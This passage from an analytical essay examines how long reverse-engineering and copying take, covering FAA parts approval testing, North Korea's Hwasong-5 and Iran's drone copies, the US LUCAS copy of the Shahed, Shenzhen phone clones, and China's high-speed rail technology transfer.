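Strength is harder to compare than size. Many applicants test a few originals and a few copies, find no statistically significant difference, and conclude that the two are equivalent. But a small sample can easily miss a real difference, so this method rewards firms for testing less. The FAA draft instead assumes that the parts differ by more than an allowed amount and asks the applicant to show otherwise. The number of originals needed, and the equal number of copies, is

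N = 2s²(z₁ + z₂)² / d²,

where s is the standard deviation among parts, d is the allowed difference between the averages, and z₁ and z₂ depend on how much risk of error the FAA will accept. In the draft's example, s is 8, d is 5 and the z values are 1.28 and 1.64, which gives 44 originals and 44 copies. Halving the allowed difference would raise the number to 176 of each. Strength tests usually destroy the part, so the firm would have to buy all those originals in order to break them.

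ARSA's *Preventing Burdensome AC for PMA Applications* reports that six trade associations objected to the draft, telling the FAA it would be an unnecessary burden to imply that every application needs such statistics. MARPA, one of the six, had made a related point about earlier guidance. Its *FAA Issues Statistical Analysis Guidance* (2014) says applicants typically don't compare two populations of parts, because they derive tolerances from the originals and then manufacture within them. This is a good argument about dimensions, where staying inside the measured range is already cautious, but it is less convincing for strength or fatigue life, which a factory can't measure on each part it sells.

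### Published times

Developing test procedures and testing prototypes take 36 per cent of the staff hours needed to copy a small mechanical item and 56 per cent for an electronic one, according to the Department of Defense's guide. Including reviews of drawings, quality and ease of manufacture raises the shares to 45 and 66 per cent. Because the guide covers only staff time, it leaves out the days a part spends on a test rig and the months an application spends waiting for approval. Laboratory analysis of a plastic part can by itself add a month.

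According to the same handbook, the most convincing evidence that a copy is equivalent to the original comes from testing to failure by overload, fatigue, vibration or temperature.

A new supplier to the US military may also need source approval, which is permission to sell a part that the government otherwise buys only from approved makers. Wilde (2018), in *Source Approval Request (SAR)*, gives the timetable at the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys spare parts for the armed forces. Staff have 5 days to log and forward an application and 15 for a first review. The engineers responsible for the weapon then have 90 days to evaluate it. The agency takes another 15 days to consider their answer and 5 to notify the supplier, for a total of 130 days. Each request for missing data can add 30 more, and the engineers may require qualification tests even if they find the application satisfactory.

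The queue suggests that many applications took longer. In the 2017 fiscal year, Wilde's office received 282 applications, approved 111, rejected 114 and had 144 pending. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take nearly eight months. Some of the delay may have come from applicants who were slow to send data. The office estimated that the pending applications could save $30.9 million a year, so each month of waiting potentially cost about $2.6 million.

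For civil parts, the vendor Prime Propulsion advises firms to allow nine to eighteen months for test and computation on complex or engine-critical parts, and sometimes longer if the FAA has comments. Simple parts approved as identical can take a few months. These are planning figures from a company blog, not measured averages.

### Time on the test rig

Some of those months are unavoidable. The FAA's standard endurance test for a new type of engine requires 150 hours of running, which takes less than a week nonstop or about four weeks of eight-hour days. The FAA's *Comparative Endurance Test Method to Show Durability for Parts Manufacturer Approval* (2009) sets out a comparative test through which copied blades and some other parts can qualify. A fatigue test that loads a part ten million times takes almost six days at 20 cycles a second, or nearly four months at one cycle a second.

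A firm with enough test rigs can test dozens of parts in the time it takes to test one. More rigs don't help as much when a part fails, because engineers must change the design or the process before starting another round. One failure late in a long test can therefore add more time than testing many more samples would.

Accelerated tests can shorten each round, but only if they damage the part in the same way as normal use. Running a fatigue test faster works well until the metal heats up or the damage starts to depend on time as well as the number of cycles. Creep tests go faster at higher temperatures. By the Larson–Miller relation, a turbine blade that would last 10,000 hours (about 14 months) at 800 °C should last only 100 hours under the same load at just under 900 °C. But the extra heat can change the tiny particles that strengthen the alloy, in which case the short test doesn't reliably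 predict the blade's life at 800 °C. Corrosion tests are especially hard to speed up reliably. A heated salt-spray cabinet can corrode a part in weeks, but the results may rank two coatings in the wrong order because the cabinet lacks the dry spells, sunlight and pollution of real weather.

Simulation can replace some tests once other tests have provided data for it. The FAA suggests that a firm could test part of the range of permitted dimensions and cover the rest with calculations calibrated against those tests. Calculations can also identify the combination of dimensions that produces the highest stress, so that the firm can test it first. They help much less if the copier has misjudged the heat treatment, because the model will contain the same mistake. Similarly, an FAA method for comparing the vibration and fatigue of blades applies only if the copy's material, mass and geometry are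 at least equal to the original's.

For a metal part that passes the first time, the tests themselves probably take a few weeks to a few months. If that rough estimate is right, much of the nine to eighteen months goes to making test pieces, preparing and reviewing documents, and waiting.

### Time spent on paperwork

Governments could shorten the wait for approval without changing the tests. The FAA already lets authorised organisations do much of the review, and its own engineers look less closely at low-risk applications. The agency also tells its engineers to warn applicants when its workload or priorities will delay a project, so at least part of the delay comes from a shortage of reviewers.

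Each military service has its own procedure for source approval, according to DSIAC, a Defense Department information centre. A supplier whose part fits both an Army and a Navy vehicle may therefore have to prove the same thing to both services. DSIAC calls the burden of source approval and other administrative processes the industry's top challenge.

One authority may not accept another's approval. The non-profit research organisation MITRE (2021) reported that the US Air Force had not approved any parts with an FAA Parts Manufacturer Approval since 2012. One reason was a belief that military aircraft fly too differently from civil ones. This concern is reasonable for fighters, whose engines may go from low to full power many times in one flight, but weaker for transport aircraft that fly much like airliners. MITRE also found that nobody in the Air Force was responsible for getting such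 parts approved, a problem that better tests would not solve.

### Accepting the risk in wartime

Wartime users have shortened both testing and paperwork by ordering copies before knowing how well they worked. This was easiest to justify for the JB-2, which had no crew. At the success rate the US Navy later recorded, an army would need about 18 missiles for every ten successful flights. The same approach was much more dangerous for the crews who tested the first 20 Tu-4s.

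Even a short test catches common faults. If a product works n times in a row without failing, its user can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. The T24 machine gun malfunctioned about once every 31 rounds, so a hundred rounds would almost certainly have exposed the problem. It would take about 30,000 flights without a failure to show with the same confidence that an aircraft part fails on fewer than one flight in 10,000. An army in a hurry can therefore avoid buying a gun that jams often, but it has to accept rarer faults or find them in service.

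The risk of starting production before the tests are finished is that every unit built in the meantime may have the same fault. A factory that makes ten aircraft a month and discovers a fault after eight months will have 80 faulty aircraft. If repairing each one takes a fifth as much work as building a new one, the repairs will use up 1.6 months of production, and the factory will still be well ahead of one that waited. If the aircraft have to be scrapped, the factory will have wasted eight months of labour and materials and will have no more usable aircraft than if it had waited.

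## Copying weapons under sanctions in Iran and North Korea

North Korea and Iran have both copied weapons that no government would sell them, despite having much smaller industries than the Soviet Union or China. By the usual account, North Korea launched its copy of a Soviet ballistic missile within about five years of getting the original, though some specialists doubt that it copied the missile at all. Iran displayed a copy of an American stealth drone two and a half years after capturing one, but the display proved only that Iran could reproduce the drone's shape.

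### The usual account of the Hwasong-5

The missile was the Scud-B, which carries a one-tonne warhead about 300 kilometres. *A History of Ballistic Missile Development in the DPRK* (Bermudez 1999) gives the fullest version of the usual account. The Soviet Union would not supply the missile, and in 1978 China cancelled a missile it was developing partly for North Korea. Egypt, which had fallen out with Moscow, gave North Korea a few Scuds in 1979 or 1980. North Korea apparently fired none of them and had its engineers use them as models.

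The engineers finished the first prototypes of their copy, the Hwasong-5, by early 1984. They launched six that April and September, and three failed. Bermudez thinks these prototypes had North Korean bodies and fuel tanks but engines and guidance systems taken from the Egyptian missiles. If so, the engineers had not yet copied the hardest parts. According to Bermudez, limited production began in 1985 and full production in 1986. He estimates that output rose from four or five missiles a month to eight or ten by 1987–88.

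Iran helped pay for North Korea's Hwasong-5 missile programme and became its main customer. In June 1987 it agreed to buy 90 to 100 of the missiles as part of a $500 million arms deal. It fired about 77 of them at Iraqi cities over 52 days in 1988. CSIS's *Hwasong-5* puts total production at about 300 missiles.

Before the Scud project, China had helped North Korea make anti-aircraft and anti-ship missiles, first with technical assistance and complete missiles, then with kits of parts to assemble. During the project, China also trained North Korean engineers and supplied good machine tools, and Egypt exchanged engineers and documents with North Korea. Bermudez rejects claims that the Soviet Union helped too, but even by his account, North Korea did not develop the Hwasong-5 solely by examining Scud missiles.

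### The case that the missiles were Soviet

The German rocket engineer Markus Schiller disputes most of this. In *Characterizing the North Korean nuclear missile threat* (2012), a report for the RAND Corporation, he tests five hypotheses about the missile programme against the available data and finds "Bluff" the most plausible. He and his colleague Robert Schmucker, a former UN weapons inspector in Iraq, had already set out the argument in *The DPRK Missile Show* (2010), where they conclude that North Korea's Scuds were original Soviet missiles.

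Schmucker and Schiller's argument relies heavily on how few tests North Korea carried out. Early Soviet and American programmes needed about 100 launches for each type of missile, and even experienced countries need at least a dozen. Some of those launches test the production line rather than the design, so a country copying a missile needs them too. Schmucker and Schiller count only four North Korean Scud launches between 1984 and 1986, yet the missiles that reached Iran apparently worked.

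They also argue that the missiles look too much like the originals to be copies. In 2002 the Spanish navy stopped a North Korean ship carrying Scuds to Yemen, and photographs showed that the missiles matched Soviet ones down to the Cyrillic markings. The Soviet Union had built thousands of Scuds, and one of its two factories could make 300 a year, as many as North Korea is supposed to have made in total. Soviet production ended in 1987, the year North Korea began exporting. Iraq had received almost 1,000 Scuds, but UN inspectors found that it had been unable to reproduce them.

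Schmucker and Schiller go too far when they say that reverse engineering a missile is impossible and that nobody has proved a case of it. Soviet engineers copied the Sidewinder in about two years, although they may have had stolen plans. Schmucker and Schiller also cite American firms' failure to build a Russian rocket engine under licence, but this is weak evidence because the Americans could keep buying the engine from Russia.

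The small number of tests has other possible explanations. Joshua Pollack's *Why So Few Nodong Tests?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) suggests that North Korea may have been willing to field a missile after fewer tests, and that customers' launches could have served as part of the development effort. The article is about the Nodong, a larger North Korean missile, but both points apply to the Hwasong-5. Iran's 77 launches would have revealed any common fault, and a user aiming at cities could accept many small faults, as with the JB-2. The United Arab Emirates, however, bought 25 of the missiles in 1989, disliked their quality and put them in storage.

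Timing is a bigger problem for the theory. Pollack points out in Arms Control Wonk's *What Is North Korea Capable Of?* (2009) that specialists at the main Soviet design bureau for such missiles began taking outside work in large numbers only in 1990, as their pay collapsed. In 1987 the Soviet state still controlled its missile stocks, and it was arming Iraq while refusing to sell Scuds to Iran. Secretly supplying Iran through North Korea would have required either a remarkable theft or a decision in Moscow to arm both sides.

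A declassified CIA assessment, *Egypt* (1988), also supports the usual account. Egyptian officers spent about 18 months in North Korea in 1984–85 studying the Scud, and by September 1986 the two countries were assembling missiles in Egypt. Egypt was paying for help meant to let it make every component itself. The CIA's analysts thought that even assembly would soon stop without North Korean advice. Egypt would probably not have paid for this help if North Korea had only been reselling Soviet missiles, unless North Korea had deceived it.

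### When the copying began

The copying delay depends on when North Korea received its first Scuds, and the sources differ on that date by more than a decade. The third row of the table comes from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments*.

| Account | First Scuds arrive | Time to first launches, April 1984 | Time to full production, 1986 |
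|---|---|---|---|
| Pollack | As early as 1972 | Up to 12 years | Up to 15 years |
| Bermudez | 1979 or 1980 | 3–5 years | 5–8 years |
| Center for Nonproliferation Studies | 1981 | 2–3 years | 4–6 years |
| CIA | 1983 | 4–15 months | 2–4 years |

If the Scuds arrived in 1983, as the CIA thought, the 1984 launches came suspiciously early, and the missiles were probably Egyptian Scuds or built mostly from Egyptian Scud parts. But the agency also dated the end of the work later than Bermudez does. *Trends in North Korea's Ground Forces* (1986), written that December, still listed a Scud-type missile as under development. If the Scuds arrived in 1983 and exports began in July 1987, the project took about four years, close to the delay on Bermudez's dates. The agency was not certain about any of this, and according to another CIA paper, its analysts were not sure who had supplied the first Scuds.

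### What would settle the dispute

Taking apart a Hwasong-5 delivered in the late 1980s would probably settle where it was made. The alloys, welds and machining marks would show whether it came from the same factories as a known Soviet Scud. A part made after Soviet production ended would be strong evidence of manufacture elsewhere. The missiles sold to the Emirates would be ideal to examine, and they were still in storage as of 1998. Bermudez mentions speculation that the purchase was partly an American operation to obtain North Korean weapons. If so, the United States may have known the answer for decades.

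Records from the two Soviet factories would also help. If they accounted for every missile, Schmucker and Schiller's theory would be much weaker, while a few hundred missing missiles would support it. The 2002 photographs are inconclusive. They are good evidence that the missiles on that ship were Soviet, but North Korea could have bought those in the 1990s. A strict copier might also have reproduced the markings, as Tupolev's engineers reproduced a repair patch.

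The evidence for Russian help with later missiles is much stronger. Russian authorities caught missile specialists at an airport in 1992, and even Pollack accepts that engineers from their bureau helped North Korea duplicate a Soviet submarine missile. Schiller (2019), in *The Scope of Foreign Assistance to North Korea's Missile Program*, argues that outside support may have continued up to the intercontinental missile tests of 2017. Russian help with later missiles does not imply that the Scuds of 1987 were Soviet.

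The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, since one could count a missile with a Korean body and a foreign engine as a copy and the other could count it as an import. North Korea probably did learn to make most of the Hwasong-5, using some foreign components at first. If so, four or five years is a fair estimate of the delay for a small industry with Chinese training and machine tools, but probably too short for one without them.

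### Likeness and performance in Iran

In December 2011 Iran captured a largely intact RQ-170, a secret American reconnaissance drone built to be hard to detect by radar. Iranian television showed it within days. In May 2014 Iran displayed what it called a copy, and that November it released film of one in flight. The display and the film let outsiders check only the outline, which a skilled workshop could have reproduced from photographs and measurements.

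The first independent evidence came in February 2018, when an Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had crossed into Israel from the direction of Syria. Israeli officers said it was a copy of the RQ-170. So about six years after capturing the original, Iran could build an aircraft of the same shape and fly it on a real mission. But Israel said it had tracked the drone throughout its flight, so the copy evidently wasn't stealthy enough to avoid detection by a well-equipped opponent. The original's ability to avoid radar depends on materials and precise manufacture as well as shape. There is also no public evidence that Iran matched the original's sensors.

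Iran also built smaller versions, including one with a propeller, which suggests that its engineers used the captured drone as a source of ideas for aircraft they could afford, much as German engineers had used the bazooka. Iran may never have produced a drone equal to the RQ-170, so six years is a poor measure of how long it takes to copy one.

The Toophan anti-tank missile is a better example of a working copy. Iran bought the American TOW missile in the 1970s, along with training and support, and used it for years before making its own version. Most accounts date mass production to 1988. Iran had plenty of TOWs to study, having secretly received about 2,000 more in 1985–86 in the arms deals that became the Iran–Contra affair. Iran's allies have since fired Toophans in several wars, so the missile plainly works, but no public trials compare its accuracy or failure rate with the TOW's.

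It is hard to tell when Iran decided to copy the TOW. If it did so when the war with Iraq began in 1980, it took about eight years to reach production, much of that time under bombardment. North Korea seems to have copied a Soviet anti-tank missile faster. Bermudez reports that it obtained examples in 1974 and had its copy in service by the late 1970s. But the Soviet missile was older and simpler than the TOW, and North Korea was at peace.

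### Buying the parts

Iran's more recent drones contain many parts that Iran neither designed nor copied. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that examines weapons recovered in war zones, took apart Iranian drones that Russia had used against Ukraine. In November 2022 it reported that their components carried the names of more than 70 manufacturers in 13 countries and territories. Companies based in the United States had made 82 per cent of the components the investigators could identify, which were mostly electronic. The companies had usually sold the parts legally to distributors, which lost track of them several sales later.

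North Korea does the same. According to NK News' *North Korea used US parts in ballistic missile Russia fired at Ukraine*, the same investigators found that over 75 per cent of the components they documented in a missile fired at Kharkiv in January 2024 came from American suppliers. Date marks showed that the missile was assembled no earlier than March 2023. The argument about the Hwasong-5 lacks this kind of evidence.

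Buying a part lets the copier skip most of two phases. To reproduce a satellite navigation chip from a sample, Iran would need to find out what it was made of, obtain very pure materials and build a factory that few countries could equip. If Iran buys the chip, the manufacturer has already done all of that and tested the result. Iran's engineers only need to know what the chip does and how to connect it. They still have to make the whole drone work, but they can usually fix a failure at that stage by changing a connection or a program, without developing a new industrial process.

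Smuggling works for parts with a large civilian market. A fighter's turbine blades have no such market, which is one reason China could not get them this way. A copier that imports parts also still depends on its suppliers, as Shenyang did when Russia provided the engines for the J-11. Russia was the only source of that engine, but hundreds of dealers may stock the same chip, and a copier who can no longer get one type can often redesign the circuit to use another.

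Iran copied the engine of the Shahed-136, a cheap propeller-driven drone that flies into its target and explodes. In 2023, Conflict Armament Research traced the design to a small German aircraft engine whose technology Iran had acquired illicitly almost 20 years earlier. A piston engine of this size is far easier to make than a jet engine, and the drone's engine has to last for only one flight.

### The American copy of the Shahed

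The United States has in turn copied the Shahed-136. A US official told TWZ (*U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat*) that the military had obtained a Shahed and reverse-engineered it. The copy, called LUCAS, comes from SpektreWorks, a small company in Arizona.

SOAA's *The Rise of America's LUCAS Drone* says the drone went "from concept to development in just 18 months" and the Pentagon unveiled it in July 2025. If the 18 months ended with the unveiling, work began around January 2024. The first LUCAS drones were at a base in the Middle East by 23 November 2025, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Establishes Task Force to Employ One-Way-Attack Drones in Middle East* (2025). The Navy launched one from a ship on 16 December, and American forces first used LUCAS in combat on 28 February 2026, against Iran. Defense One's *Shahed drone meets clone in US war on Iran* (2026)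 reports that Iran responded with a wave of Shaheds.

Counting from January 2024, LUCAS therefore took about a year and a half to unveil, just under two years to deploy and just over two to reach combat. According to the military's announcement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, the unit that operates the drones was formed four months after the defence secretary ordered faster purchases of cheap drones. Those four months don't include the drone's development, because it existed before the order. Development may also have started before January 2024, since SpektreWorks had built a target drone that imitated the Shahed for air-defence training.

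The count could also reasonably start in September 2022, when Ukraine began collecting wrecked Shaheds, more than three years before LUCAS reached combat. As with the jerrycan, the copier seems to have spent much of that time deciding whether it wanted the product.

Iran took about three times as long to get its version of the RQ-170 into confirmed use as the United States took with LUCAS, its version of the Shahed. The difference is weak evidence about the skill of the two countries' engineers, because the RQ-170 was an advanced jet and the Shahed was designed to be cheap. American engineers could also buy the electronics openly, often from the companies whose chips were in the original. They also didn't try to match the Shahed exactly. LUCAS has the same triangular shape but is much lighter and carries a smaller warhead.

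Russia's production of the Shahed-136 gives some idea of how much the maker's help speeds up copying. Russia reportedly agreed with Iran in November 2022 to build the drone in Russia, and Iran supplied kits and know-how. By July 2023, about eight months later, Ukraine was recovering drones that Conflict Armament Research identified as a Russian-made version. LUCAS took roughly three times as long to reach combat, though Russia was fighting a major war and needed the drones more urgently. By mid-2025, when the United States had yet to deploy its first LUCAS squadron, Ukrainian military intelligence estimated Russia's output of Shahed-type drones at more than 2,000 a month.

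## Shenzhen phone clones and components anyone could buy

In the late 2000s, firms in Shenzhen with a few dozen employees could bring out a phone that looked like a Nokia or an iPhone within a few months, and sometimes within weeks. They bought the difficult parts from companies that already made them, as Iran did for the electronics in its drones, but they did this for almost the whole product. The Chinese call these phones *shanzhai*, after the mountain strongholds of outlaws in a classic novel. *The Informal Economy in the Era of Information Revolution and Globalization* (Gao, 2011) reports estimates that only 20 to 30 per cent of them were outright copies of a brand-name model. Most of the rest were cheap phones that the makers designed themselves and often sold without paying tax or getting official approval.

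### From chipset to finished phone

The baseband chipset, which handles communication with the network, is the hardest part of a basic mobile phone to make. Around 2000, a company that bought this chipset still had to design a circuit board around it and write much of the phone's software. Nokia and Motorola had engineers for this work, but small firms did not.

MediaTek, a Taiwanese company that designed chips for DVD players, began developing a phone chipset in 2001. Ding and Pan (2011), in *Platforms, Network Effects and Small Business Dynamics in China*, draw on fieldwork to describe how the product changed. MediaTek combined the radio and multimedia functions in one chipset and supplied an operating system, a music player and camera software with it. But when MediaTek approached phone makers in mainland China in 2003, established brands doubted the chipset's quality and small firms couldn't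 design a phone around it. MediaTek then added a reference design (a worked-out plan for the main circuit board), source code and design notes. Engineers call this kind of bundle a turnkey solution, because the buyer has little left to develop before starting production.

About 500 design houses in Shenzhen and Shanghai bought these chipsets, adapted the reference design and sold circuit boards with the components soldered on. Their customers were some 2,000 firms that Ding and Pan call system integrators, about 1,650 of which had 5 to 30 employees. An integrator chose the features, hired a design company to draw the case, and bought the screen, camera and other parts. It then assembled the phones or paid a contract factory to do so.

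According to Gao, the slowest step was making the mould, the metal form that shapes the plastic case. This took several months elsewhere but only a couple of weeks in Shenzhen. A mould cost 150,000 to 300,000 yuan, so several integrators might share one, and others bought ready-made cases in popular shapes.

Everything else was close by. The electronics markets around North Huaqiang Avenue had about 30,000 booths, and suppliers of more than 200 phone parts worked within 20 kilometres of the city. If a part failed during testing, its supplier could deliver a new one within an hour, while a firm in another city might have waited days or weeks.

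Shenzhen had learned to absorb new technology by making simpler products. Its small assemblers and their neighbours raised their output of video disc players from 600,000 in 1995 to 10 million in 1997, then moved on to DVD players, pagers and music players. When MediaTek's chipset arrived, the region already had plenty of mould makers and circuit-board factories, and the chipset would have been much less useful to a city without them.

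### How long a new model took

The table includes a later figure from Lindtner, Greenspan and Li, in *Designed in Shenzhen*, an ethnographic study of the city's electronics makers.

| Account | Period | Time to develop a phone | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | 2001 | 1,000 days | 10 million yuan |
| Gao | 2003 | 100 days | 1 million yuan |
| Ding and Pan, other chipsets | 2003 | 6–12 months | Not given |
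| Ding and Pan, MediaTek chipset | 2003 | 3–4 months, 6 at most | Not given |
| Gao | 2008 | 30 days | 300,000 yuan |
| Gao | 2009 | 15 days | 150,000 yuan |
| Lindtner and colleagues | About 2012–14 | 29 days | Not given |

Gao's costs all work out at exactly 10,000 yuan a day, so somebody probably calculated them from the times. The figure of 1,000 days for 2001 is also hard to reconcile with the 6 to 12 months that design houses needed two years later without MediaTek's help.

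Ding and Pan's comparison is more useful because it covers different chipsets in the same year. It suggests that the turnkey package cut development time by at least half. However, they seem to have got the figures from a MediaTek manager, and the faster time came from a design house that MediaTek had set up to promote its chipset. MediaTek's finance chief made a similar claim in NextBillion's *Welcome to China’s “Wild West” of Capitalism*, saying that small makers needed under four months for a new phone and large global firms needed nine.

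The three or four months probably include designing a new board, while the times of 15 to 30 days are plausible only if the firm started with a finished board. A new mould would still take nearly all of the 15 days, so the fastest phones must have used existing moulds or cases.

None of these times clearly includes official approval, which most integrators skipped. Only about 350 of the 2,000 had permission to produce phones. Government testing could once take three months at a single centre in Beijing. By about 2010 it took 20 days and cost 250,000 yuan, which would still have more than doubled the time needed to release a phone developed in 15 days. Customers bore some of the risk of skipping it. Gao reports that owners returned 20 per cent of Chinese-made phones for repair in 2002, though the rate later fell to 4 or 5 per cent.

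Small firms could still produce in volume. Andrew Huang, an American hardware engineer who often visited Shenzhen, described one phone maker in *Tech Trend*, a 2009 post on his blog, Bunnie Studios. The shop had fewer than 250 staff and made over 200,000 phones a month, in batches as small as a few hundred.

Estimates of total output depend on what counts as shanzhai. Ding and Pan estimate 400 million phones in 2010 by subtracting the shipments of the ten biggest Chinese brands from the number of chipsets of the main type sold to Chinese manufacturers. This counts every smaller manufacturer as shanzhai, including the legal ones. The research firm iSuppli counted only "grey-market" phones, meaning counterfeits and other phones that evaded the rules. It put shipments at 37 million in 2005, according to Circuits Assembly's *Shades of Gray China Cellphone Market Causing Concern* (2009), and at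 228 million in 2010, according to eWeek's *Business in China's Mobile Phone Gray Market Slowing* (2010).

By iSuppli's figures, output doubled about every 1.9 years, although firms needed only weeks or months to produce a new model. At that speed, copying no longer limited growth. Demand was a more likely limit, since anyone with a little capital could enter the business.

### What the makers copied

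According to Gao, the clone makers could not recover the design of the chips or software from a finished phone, so they copied mainly its appearance and trademark, sometimes changing a letter to make "Nckia" or "Scny". Ding and Pan add that they also imitated the menus, and that a copy's actual performance could differ greatly from the original's. But Gao repeats a Korean newspaper's report that Samsung tested a copy of one of its touch-screen phones and found it as good as the original.

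In Bunnie Studios' *The $12 Gongkai Phone*, Huang describes taking apart a phone he bought in Shenzhen for $12. It had just two major chips, one of them a MediaTek chip that cost about $2. Its software prompted the user to plug in headphones to use the radio, but the phone had no headphone socket. The maker had evidently installed MediaTek's standard software without adapting it to the hardware.

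Lindtner and colleagues interviewed a manager whose team had made an iPad copy that reached Chinese shops before Apple released the iPad. Li, one of those colleagues, recalled in comments on the Institute for the Future's website that several makers had built giant iPhones because of rumours about what the iPad would look like. These makers could do this because they were copying only an appearance, and the working parts of a tablet were already for sale.

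### Gongkai

Huang found that he could download circuit diagrams, board layouts and software tools for a phone much like his $12 one. He called this sharing *gongkai*, a Chinese word for "open", rather than the usual Chinese term for open source, because many of the documents were copyrighted and some were marked confidential. Bunnie Studios' *From Gongkai to Open Source* explains that the owners tolerated the sharing because engineers needed the documents to build phones around a company's chips, so the company sold more chips as the documents spread. The phone makers also shared parts lists and improvements with one another, and shunned anyone who broke the rules.

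Some sellers gave designs away openly. Lindtner and colleagues followed a large parts distributor whose design house produced about 130 "public boards" a year. The distributor gave potential customers the boards, circuit diagrams and component lists for free, and made its money by selling the components.

MediaTek charged about $200,000 for a licence, compared with the millions charged by leading chipmakers, and did almost nothing about the many firms that never paid. Ding and Pan report that unlicensed design houses got the development software from friends and former colleagues. Engineers who changed jobs brought fixes for software faults with them, much as visitors had spread the knack of building Collins's lasers.

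A design house therefore had most of a technical data package for the circuit board, and the chipset maker had written much of it. The design house had to copy only the case and the look of the menus from the original phone. The clone makers' speed is very weak evidence of how fast anyone could copy a phone's electronics from the phone alone.

The history of the design houses suggests how much the package mattered. Most of them trace back to engineers who left the Chinese equipment maker ZTE or Motorola's Chinese branch. More than 90 per cent of those founded in a first wave in 1999 went bankrupt, while most of those founded in 2004, after MediaTek's package became available, survived. The phone market had also grown by then, but differences in skill are unlikely to explain the change because the founders had similar backgrounds.

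### The hardest component that nobody will sell

The phone clones suggest a general rule, that a copying delay depends mainly on the hardest component the copier cannot buy. If separate teams work on all the components at once, the delay is roughly

T ≈ max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ) + A,

where T₁ to Tₙ are the times needed to obtain each component and A is the time needed to make them work together and test the result. Buying a component reduces its time to that of a delivery.

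Suppose a chipset takes two years to develop, a circuit board three months and a case two weeks, all worked on at the same time, and that assembly and testing then take another two weeks. A copier who has to develop everything needs just over two years. One who can buy the chipset needs three and a half months, and one who can also buy the board needs a month. Making the case in a day would not help the first copier finish sooner, because the chipset would still take two years.

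The rule fits several of the military copies. The Tu-4 was late mainly because Soviet factories had to learn to make equipment that the United States would not sell. China got its J-11B fighter into service while its own engine was still unreliable, because it could buy engines from Russia. But the rule helps less when the difficulty is in fitting the parts together. The T24 machine gun had no especially difficult component, but it failed because its dimensions did not suit its ammunition.

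The clone makers never made the chips themselves, and even using one independently could be difficult. Huang and a colleague spent about a year, part-time, studying a MediaTek phone chip just so they could run their own software on it. Connecting it to a circuit board was fairly easy because they had leaked documents and working phones to examine. But the documents covered only what engineers needed to assemble a phone and customise its menus. To replace the operating system, the two had to reconstruct the programming tools and work out how the chip started up. They never expected to understand all of the $3 part, which X-rays showed contained at least four separate chips.

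Reproducing the chip would have been much harder still. MediaTek, already an experienced chip designer, took about two years to develop its first phone chipset, and it left the manufacturing to other companies, whose machines are extremely hard to copy. Spreadtrum, the only mainland Chinese firm that sold a competing chipset in large numbers, was also a specialist chip company. It shipped 110 million chipsets in 2010, against MediaTek's 430 million, and the competition roughly halved MediaTek's prices. The phone makers gained a second supplier without learning to make chips.

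### When smartphones raised the bar

The iPhone, released in 2007, depended on software that Apple would not sell to other phone makers. Popular Science's *China's iClone* describes an early imitation called the miniOne. The article, as quoted on Slashdot, says that cloners would hire 20 to 40 engineers to decode the circuit boards while programmers put together an operating system with similar features, often based on the free system Linux. But for ordinary phones, a parts salesman told the New York Times in 2009 that "a company with five guys can do it", according to China Digital Times. The larger teams fit the rule, since an important component of the iPhone was not for sale.

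Google's free Android operating system soon provided a substitute. Chipmakers began selling smartphone chipsets with Android already adapted to them, so small firms could again make a smartphone without writing its most difficult software. iSuppli expected Chinese manufacturers to concentrate on Android phones from 2011, according to Microwaves & RF's *China Smartphone Shipments Explode*. An iPhone lookalike running Android still could not run Apple's apps, so manufacturers could quickly produce only a rough equivalent of the iPhone.

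The grey market peaked at 250 million phones in 2011 and then shrank. Electronics360's *Global Cellphone Gray Market Continues to Decline* (2013) gives mostly commercial reasons, including falling demand for basic phones, a growing preference for known brands and a stronger Chinese currency. The technology had not stopped the makers, since analysts expected grey-market smartphone sales to keep growing until 2014. Because the business was easy to enter, profits had also stayed thin, at about 10 yuan a phone by Gao's account. Around a third of the integrators withdrew or went bankrupt between late 2010 and mid-2011.

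Others became established brands. Ding and Pan name Tianyu, OPPO, Gionee, Guohong and BBK as former shanzhai producers that were among China's ten largest domestic phone makers by 2010. The label fits OPPO and BBK only loosely, since both had sold other electronics under their own names before they became known for phones. Xiaomi, founded in 2010, used the same network of suppliers but was never a clone maker. These companies kept buying most of their chipsets from specialists such as MediaTek and Qualcomm, as Samsung and other global brands often did.

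## High-speed rail in China, learned with the makers' help

In October 2004 China's Ministry of Railways ordered fast trains from Japanese, French and Canadian companies, on condition that they taught Chinese factories to build most of them. The first of these trains to be built in China left its factory 21 months later. Chinese engineers began with production drawings, instruction from the makers and a supply of foreign parts. They did some reverse engineering later, but the common description of China's high-speed trains as reverse-engineered overlooks this help. Because of it, the 21 months are poor evidence of how fast anyone could copy a train from the train alone, though they give an idea of how long copying takes when the maker cooperates.

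### The contracts

Trains in China ran no faster than 160 km/h in 2004, according to Caixin's *Blindfolds and Bullet Trains* (2011). That June the railway ministry invited bids for trains that could run at 200 km/h. *Chinese High Speed Rail Leapfrog Development* (Barrett, 2014) reports that a foreign company could bid only if it had already signed a technology transfer agreement with a Chinese manufacturer. The company had to hand over both its existing technology and later improvements, and the trains would carry a Chinese brand.

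Siemens asked for 350 million yuan per train plus €390 million for the technology, and left as many as 50 items of the tender unanswered. The ministry rejected the bid. Kawasaki's group charged 9.3 billion yuan for 60 trains, or 155 million each, though its trains were slower than the model Siemens had offered. When the ministry wanted 300 km/h trains the next year, Siemens lowered its prices and agreed to transfer the technology in full.

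| Foreign maker | Contract | Trains | How they were supplied | Chinese name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kawasaki group | October 2004 | 60 | 3 complete, 6 as kits, 51 built in China | CRH2 |
| Alstom | October 2004 | 60 | 3 complete, 6 as kits, 51 built in China | CRH5 |
| Bombardier joint venture | October 2004 | 20, later 40 | Assembled in China with imported bogies and propulsion | CRH1 |
| Siemens | November 2005 | 60 | Mostly built in China | CRH3 |

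The Kawasaki and Alstom contracts moved the work to China in steps. The complete trains served as patterns, and the knock-down kits let workers practise assembly before they had to make parts. Even the trains "built in China" contained many foreign components. Alstom's contract required only 65 per cent local content in the last batch (Fondazione Italia Cina, 2011). Bombardier planned to make the propulsion equipment for its first 20 trains in Sweden and the bogies, the wheeled frames under each car, in Germany (Progressive Railroading, *Bombardier-led joint venture obtains trainset order from China's Ministry of Railways*, 2004).

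### What the makers taught and what they kept

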